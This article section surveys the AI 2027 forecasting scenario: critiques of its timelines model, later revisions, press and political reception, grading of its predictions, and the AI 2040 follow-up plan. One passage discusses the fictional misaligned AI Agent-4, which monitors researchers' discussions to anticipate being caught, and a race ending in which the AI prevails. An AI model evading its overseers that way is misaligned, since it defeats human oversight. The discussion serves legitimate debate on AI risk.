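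In response to titotal's critique, Lifland also dropped an argument for acceleration based on the shrinking delay between building a model and releasing it. He accepted that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the second model, where it was partly left over from a version that predated METR's time horizons. He agreed that the write-up should have made clear that the forecasters had adjusted the dates for reaching top scores on RE-Bench instead of taking them from the fitted curve. The team paid titotal a $500 bounty. Lifland initially wrote that the critique would not move the team's overall median significantly, then edited the reply to say that it plausibly would.

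Lifland did not accept that the uncertainty made the exercise worthless. Titotal called the work a "shoddy toy model" and advised people to make plans that would hold up however AI develops. Lifland answered that forecasting AGI is important, that nobody can do it from data alone, and that publishing a flawed model at least lets others see where a forecast comes from and criticise or build on it. He considered his model the "least bad" one available. Johnson did not object to publishing such models, but thought they should begin with the assumptions that drove the result and include tests showing how much each one mattered. Johnson's objection is stronger than Titotal's because it accepts most of Lifland's defence. The supplement did list the 10% acceleration in a table of parameters, but a reader could easily miss that it affected the result so much.

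### How the dates moved

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the old models with a single one, the AI Futures Model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), it put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its predecessor had, in large part because it predicted that AI would help less before then. It also forecast an easier milestone, an automated coder, which has to be able to replace all of a company's human coders but doesn't have to do the work of 30 times as many people working 30 times as fast.

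The new model includes diminishing returns. On AXRP, Lifland explained takeoff in the model using two numbers, M and beta. M is how many tenfold increases in research effort a company gains from a tenfold increase in the efficiency of its software. Beta is how many tenfold increases in accumulated research it needs to make its software ten times more efficient. If M is greater than beta, software improves faster and faster even without more chips. The team estimates M partly from surveys about how much better the top researchers are than the median, and beta from the history of AI progress.

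Lifland had also raised his probability that time horizons would accelerate from 45% to about 90%. For the original model, he had picked a rate of acceleration that seemed "roughly reasonable". For the new one, he wrote down his estimates of how hard various jumps between horizons would be, without knowing what rate they implied, and gave some weight to fitting past data. The interview appeared in August 2026, but he and Filan had recorded it months earlier, so its figures aren't his latest.

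| Forecast | Milestone | Lifland's median | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | about 2031 | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 | not in the supplement |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | early 2032 | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2030 | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | little changed; group's timelines slightly shorter | little changed; group's timelines slightly shorter |

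*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) attributed the April shift mainly to faster-than-expected progress in coding by AI agents. METR had revised its measurements, and new models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The AI Futures Project told a reader that Lifland's doubling time was longer than Kokotajlo's because he gave more weight to a partial return to slower growth. The medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

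The date Lifland gave in April 2026 is close to the 2030 he gave a year earlier, but it is for an easier milestone. For the same milestone, his forecast was still somewhat later than it had been when AI 2027 came out.

The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), relied less on time horizons because there was no agreement on which horizon an automated coder needed, or whether any finite one would be enough. The team added two methods, one based on AI company revenue and another, which it preferred, based on coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that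 gives May 2028.

Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave basically the same answer. The agreement is weaker evidence because he had guessed the inputs to each, and the team acknowledged that it might have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views. Lifland had looked at the results of a simplified uplift model before choosing his own uplift figures. The August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any delay that governments might impose. The team admitted that its earlier forecasts had been unclear about this.

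Lifland still sets his own dates later than the model's, to allow for mistakes nobody has found and possible shortages of training data. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he was glad he had done the same in 2025, when the model's date for a superhuman coder was December 2028 and his was 2030. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to right. He allows less for unknown mistakes than he did then, because the team has tested the new model much more thoroughly.

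## Press and political reception, and how the predictions have fared

*AI 2027* drew a much larger audience than its authors expected. In a post a few weeks after publication, the team reported almost a million visitors to the website and said 166,000 people had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Lifland told AXRP that this much attention was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. The visitor count overstates readership, since many people who open a long web page don't finish it.

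Kevin Roose wrote about the scenario in the *New York Times* on 3 April 2025, the day it came out. The Star also ran the article, as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Roose had visited Kokotajlo and Lifland at their office in Berkeley. He agreed that powerful AI was coming soon, but he doubted that a superhuman coder would automatically pick up the other skills it needed for general intelligence, and he distrusted forecasts of smooth progress without bottlenecks. He still thought this kind of forecasting was worth doing. Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle research lab, told him that the forecast didn't seem "grounded in scientific evidence".

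The Lawfare podcast by Frazier and colleagues, with Kokotajlo and Lifland as guests, came out on 15 April. Vox published Kelsey Piper's article *One chilling forecast of our AI future is getting wide attention* (2025) on 23 May. Kokotajlo also appeared on the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show, and team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, wrote that people at Silicon Valley's big companies and AI labs were talking about the scenario even more than about President Trump's new tariffs.

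### What Vance read

The scenario's best-known reader was JD Vance, the US Vice President. Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for the *New York Times* on 15 May (*An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, 2025). Vance gave Douthat an interview in Rome soon afterwards, and the blogger thezvi reproduced his remarks about AI in *AI #117*. "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," Vance told Douthat, adding that he hadn't listened to the podcast. He didn't name the paper, but thezvi took him to mean *AI 2027*.

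Vance seemed to disagree with AI 2027 about the pace of change, which he expected to be relatively slow. He compared fears of mass unemployment to the mistaken prediction that cash machines would put bank tellers out of work. He was more worried about teenagers growing attached to chatbots and about AI destroying cybersecurity. Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if China didn't pause too, Americans could find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

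The story's Oversight Committee has the same worry when it votes on Agent-4. Thezvi found Vance's answer better than expected and took it as an opening bid for a pause that China would join, though Vance had made no such offer. Vance said the American government wasn't equipped to provide full-scale moral leadership on AI and hoped that Pope Leo would. He had read the scenario and discussed a pause without dismissing it, but he didn't connect the scenario to any government decision.

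The Center for AI Policy, Larsen's former advocacy group, published *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025) on the day AI 2027 launched, urging policymakers to absorb the forecast and take immediate action. Congressional staffers have also played the AI Futures Project's tabletop game. These contacts brought the scenario some attention in Washington, but they do not amount to a law or a change in policy.

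### Arguments over the story form

Yoshua Bengio, one of the reviewers thanked in *AI 2027*, recommended the scenario because a concrete story can help people notice important questions even if its details turn out to be wrong. The team's post on reactions to *AI 2027* reprints an exchange about one such question, which a general claim that companies might catch a misaligned AI would not have prompted. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, asked why Agent-4 lets OpenBrain cut its shared memory in the slowdown ending. Agent-4 knows how researchers might catch it and could read their discussions on the company network, so it should see the move coming. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or that the committee might act out of its sight. If neither explanation worked, he said, the objection counted against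 the slowdown ending, since the race ending already shows an AI that gets its way.

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Gary Marcus argued that the scenario format itself misled people. He gave events a very small chance of unfolding exactly as described, and complained that AI 2027 neither described other scenarios nor estimated their likelihood. It reminded him of an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which most people who read about a politically active woman called Linda judged her likelier to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A detailed scenario can have the same effect, because each new detail makes it less probable but easier to picture, and so easier to believe.

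Marcus was partly unfair about alternatives, since the story has two endings and its supplements give probabilities for a wide range of dates. But the authors gave no probability for the story as a whole, and Lifland's own case for the format supports Marcus's point about psychology. He told AXRP that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, which would be true even if the scenario were wrong.

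Other sceptics objected mainly to the speed. Brian Chau's article in *City Journal* had the headline *Apocalyptic Predictions About AI Aren't Based in Reality*. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued that progress would slow as AI becomes more important, because nimble start-ups turn into corporate service providers, customers use computing power that could have gone to research, and the public turns against the technology. The team replied that most development in its story is hidden from the public, and that private demonstrations would keep investors paying for the year or so the takeoff lasts. Leicht had anticipated this reply, arguing that the investment needed to get that far would itself depend on visible commercial success.

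Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main rival view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling it. They consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea. They present this as their median outcome, while *AI 2027* follows a path that Lifland and his co-authors saw as one of the most likely. The two forecasts could therefore give different dates without contradicting each other, but they do contradict each other on whether the last stages of the *AI 2027* scenario are possible.

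Lifland was pleased that even people who disagreed with the scenario often found it worth reading, and he thought newcomers to AI safety now had a clearer picture of the danger. But he told AXRP that the title had made readers focus on the year more than the team expected. He was also disappointed that people had written so few good scenarios in response. One writer, Yitzi, imagined a stock market crash, conflict over Taiwan and public protest delaying the takeoff into the 2030s. Taylor Gordon Lunt registered his own predictions in *My AI Predictions for 2027* because he thought AI 2027's were "way off".

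The team also invited bets. Diego Basch staked $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit staked $800 against the team's $100 that by April 2028 *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. The team member who announced the second bet thought they were "basically giving money away to Jan".

### The forecast that newspapers said had slipped

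The AI Futures Project published its new timelines model at the end of December 2025, and within days several newspapers and websites reported that the authors had changed their minds. The *Guardian*'s headline was *Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. *Inc* reported that the expert had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027, although even in the race ending people survive until 2030.

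The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), complaining that the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied that the authors were once confident of 2027. Several outlets had also compared the old modal year with the new model's output at median settings, which made the change look bigger than it was, and had presented that output as Kokotajlo's view when the website was showing Lifland's settings. The team then made Kokotajlo's settings the default and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

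The team's median forecasts were later than their modal year partly because most surprises cause delays. Their post on reactions gave the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Max Harms had stressed the difference between mode and median in April 2025, in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. As far as he knew, nobody involved expected things to go as fast as they do in the story.

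The newspapers still had some excuse, because Kokotajlo had told Roose that the team predicted AI agents "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so", without mentioning modes or medians. The team also admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians or new modes very prominently. The headlines were right that the forecasts had moved later. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. Both men moved their dates earlier again in April 2026.

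### Checking the story against events

In February 2026 Lifland and his colleagues graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 by estimating how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, with 100% meaning on schedule. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at about 65%, averaged across categories. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave 75%, but seven concerned computing power, and the team did not want those to dominate the result.

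By August the team's estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because the team removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025 from the later one. The benchmark predictions included a clear miss on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software problems.

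| Measure | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Company valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leader's advantage over American rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| America's advantage over China, mid-2026 | about 6 months | about 4 months on one index, perhaps more |

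How well the prediction for time horizons has held up depends on which curve is used. METR's measurements of the 80% horizon had advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph that the authors had shared. The first comparison is a fairer test of the model, but the second uses the forecast that readers had seen.

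The same simulation put the 80% horizon at about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. In November, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. That figure is for a 50% success rate, which is easier to meet, but METR measured it on a new and harder set of tasks. If the two figures were comparable, reaching 120 hours would take a little over two more doublings, or nearly eight months at METR's latest rate of one every 3.6 months, so progress is very fast but probably behind the story.

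Revenue has kept up better with the scenario, in which the leading company earns $55 billion a year by the end of 2026. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), counted $100 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic combined by July, so the larger of the two must already have had at least $50 billion. Many other forecasters were too cautious about revenue and too optimistic about benchmarks. Participants in the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half but expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, when the actual score was 81%. Revenue is an indirect measure of the story's main claim, because a company can earn more by giving customers a larger share of its computing power without getting better at research.

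The later events in AI 2027 depend on AI speeding up AI research. AI 2027 predicted that AI would make algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. A later METR study found that AI made coding between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, though METR suspected that enthusiastic AI users had been less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April 2026, gave an average estimate of 4 times. Employees of an AI company may overrate its product, and faster coding does not speed up research to the same extent.

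The team gave itself a low score on how much AI was helping research. It judged that AI was helping about as much at the end of 2025 as the team had originally assumed for the start of the story. One of the graders commented on the blog Second Thoughts that the score was low mostly because the starting point was lower than assumed, not because growth had been slower since.

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, *Decrypt* reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. In November, though, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, *The News International* reported. The October finding is weaker evidence against *AI 2027* than it seems, because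 Google was tracking overall capability, while the story's multiplier covers only algorithms, which account for about half of progress. A multiplier of 1.5 would speed up overall progress by only about 25%, which would be easy to miss over a few months.

The scenario did worse on competition and politics. In his April 2025 response, Harms doubted that one American company would pull ahead or that China would suddenly wake up to the race. He has been right on both so far. The leading American companies are nearly level, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* found no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which the scenario has it doing in mid-2026. The team thought the scenario's figure of 12% for China's share of computing power still looked reasonable. It named public concern about AI as its biggest error because the survey it had chosen showed no increase, but it suspected that the survey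 was a poor measure. People did seem to be paying much more attention to AI than a year earlier.

These results count against the view that AI 2027 was wildly wrong about the near future. They provide much less evidence about the takeoff, which doesn't start in the story until 2027. Lifland and his colleagues wrote in February that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

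### *AI 2040: Plan A*

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published on 9 July 2026, gives the recommendations that *AI 2027* had left out. Its six authors include Kokotajlo and Larsen. Axios reported that the plan calls for the United States and China to agree to a slowdown that each can verify. Several companies in several countries would then move towards superintelligence slowly and in the open, instead of racing in secret. Kokotajlo said the companies should disclose "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work. Larsen hoped to spread the dangerous part of AI development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

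Lifland described the new scenario on AXRP while the team was still writing it. Filan suggested that the team had forecast what governments would do and hoped for success in alignment when it wrote the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, and that it was now forecasting progress in alignment and hoping for better governments. Lifland agreed, saying that humanity "barely got by" in that ending and that the team now wanted to show what would give a very high chance of success. Writing a scenario forced the team to work out what rules a treaty would need and how each country would respond.

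Vance had asked Douthat whether China would stop if America did. Under the plan, neither country would have to slow down alone, but the plan doesn't explain why either government would agree. When it came out, Axios listed several obstacles: a gridlocked Congress, tensions with China and a Trump administration that had only just come around to the idea of AI safety. The *Washington Post* covered the plan the same day, with a headline about Kokotajlo's "better path". Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right policy "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".
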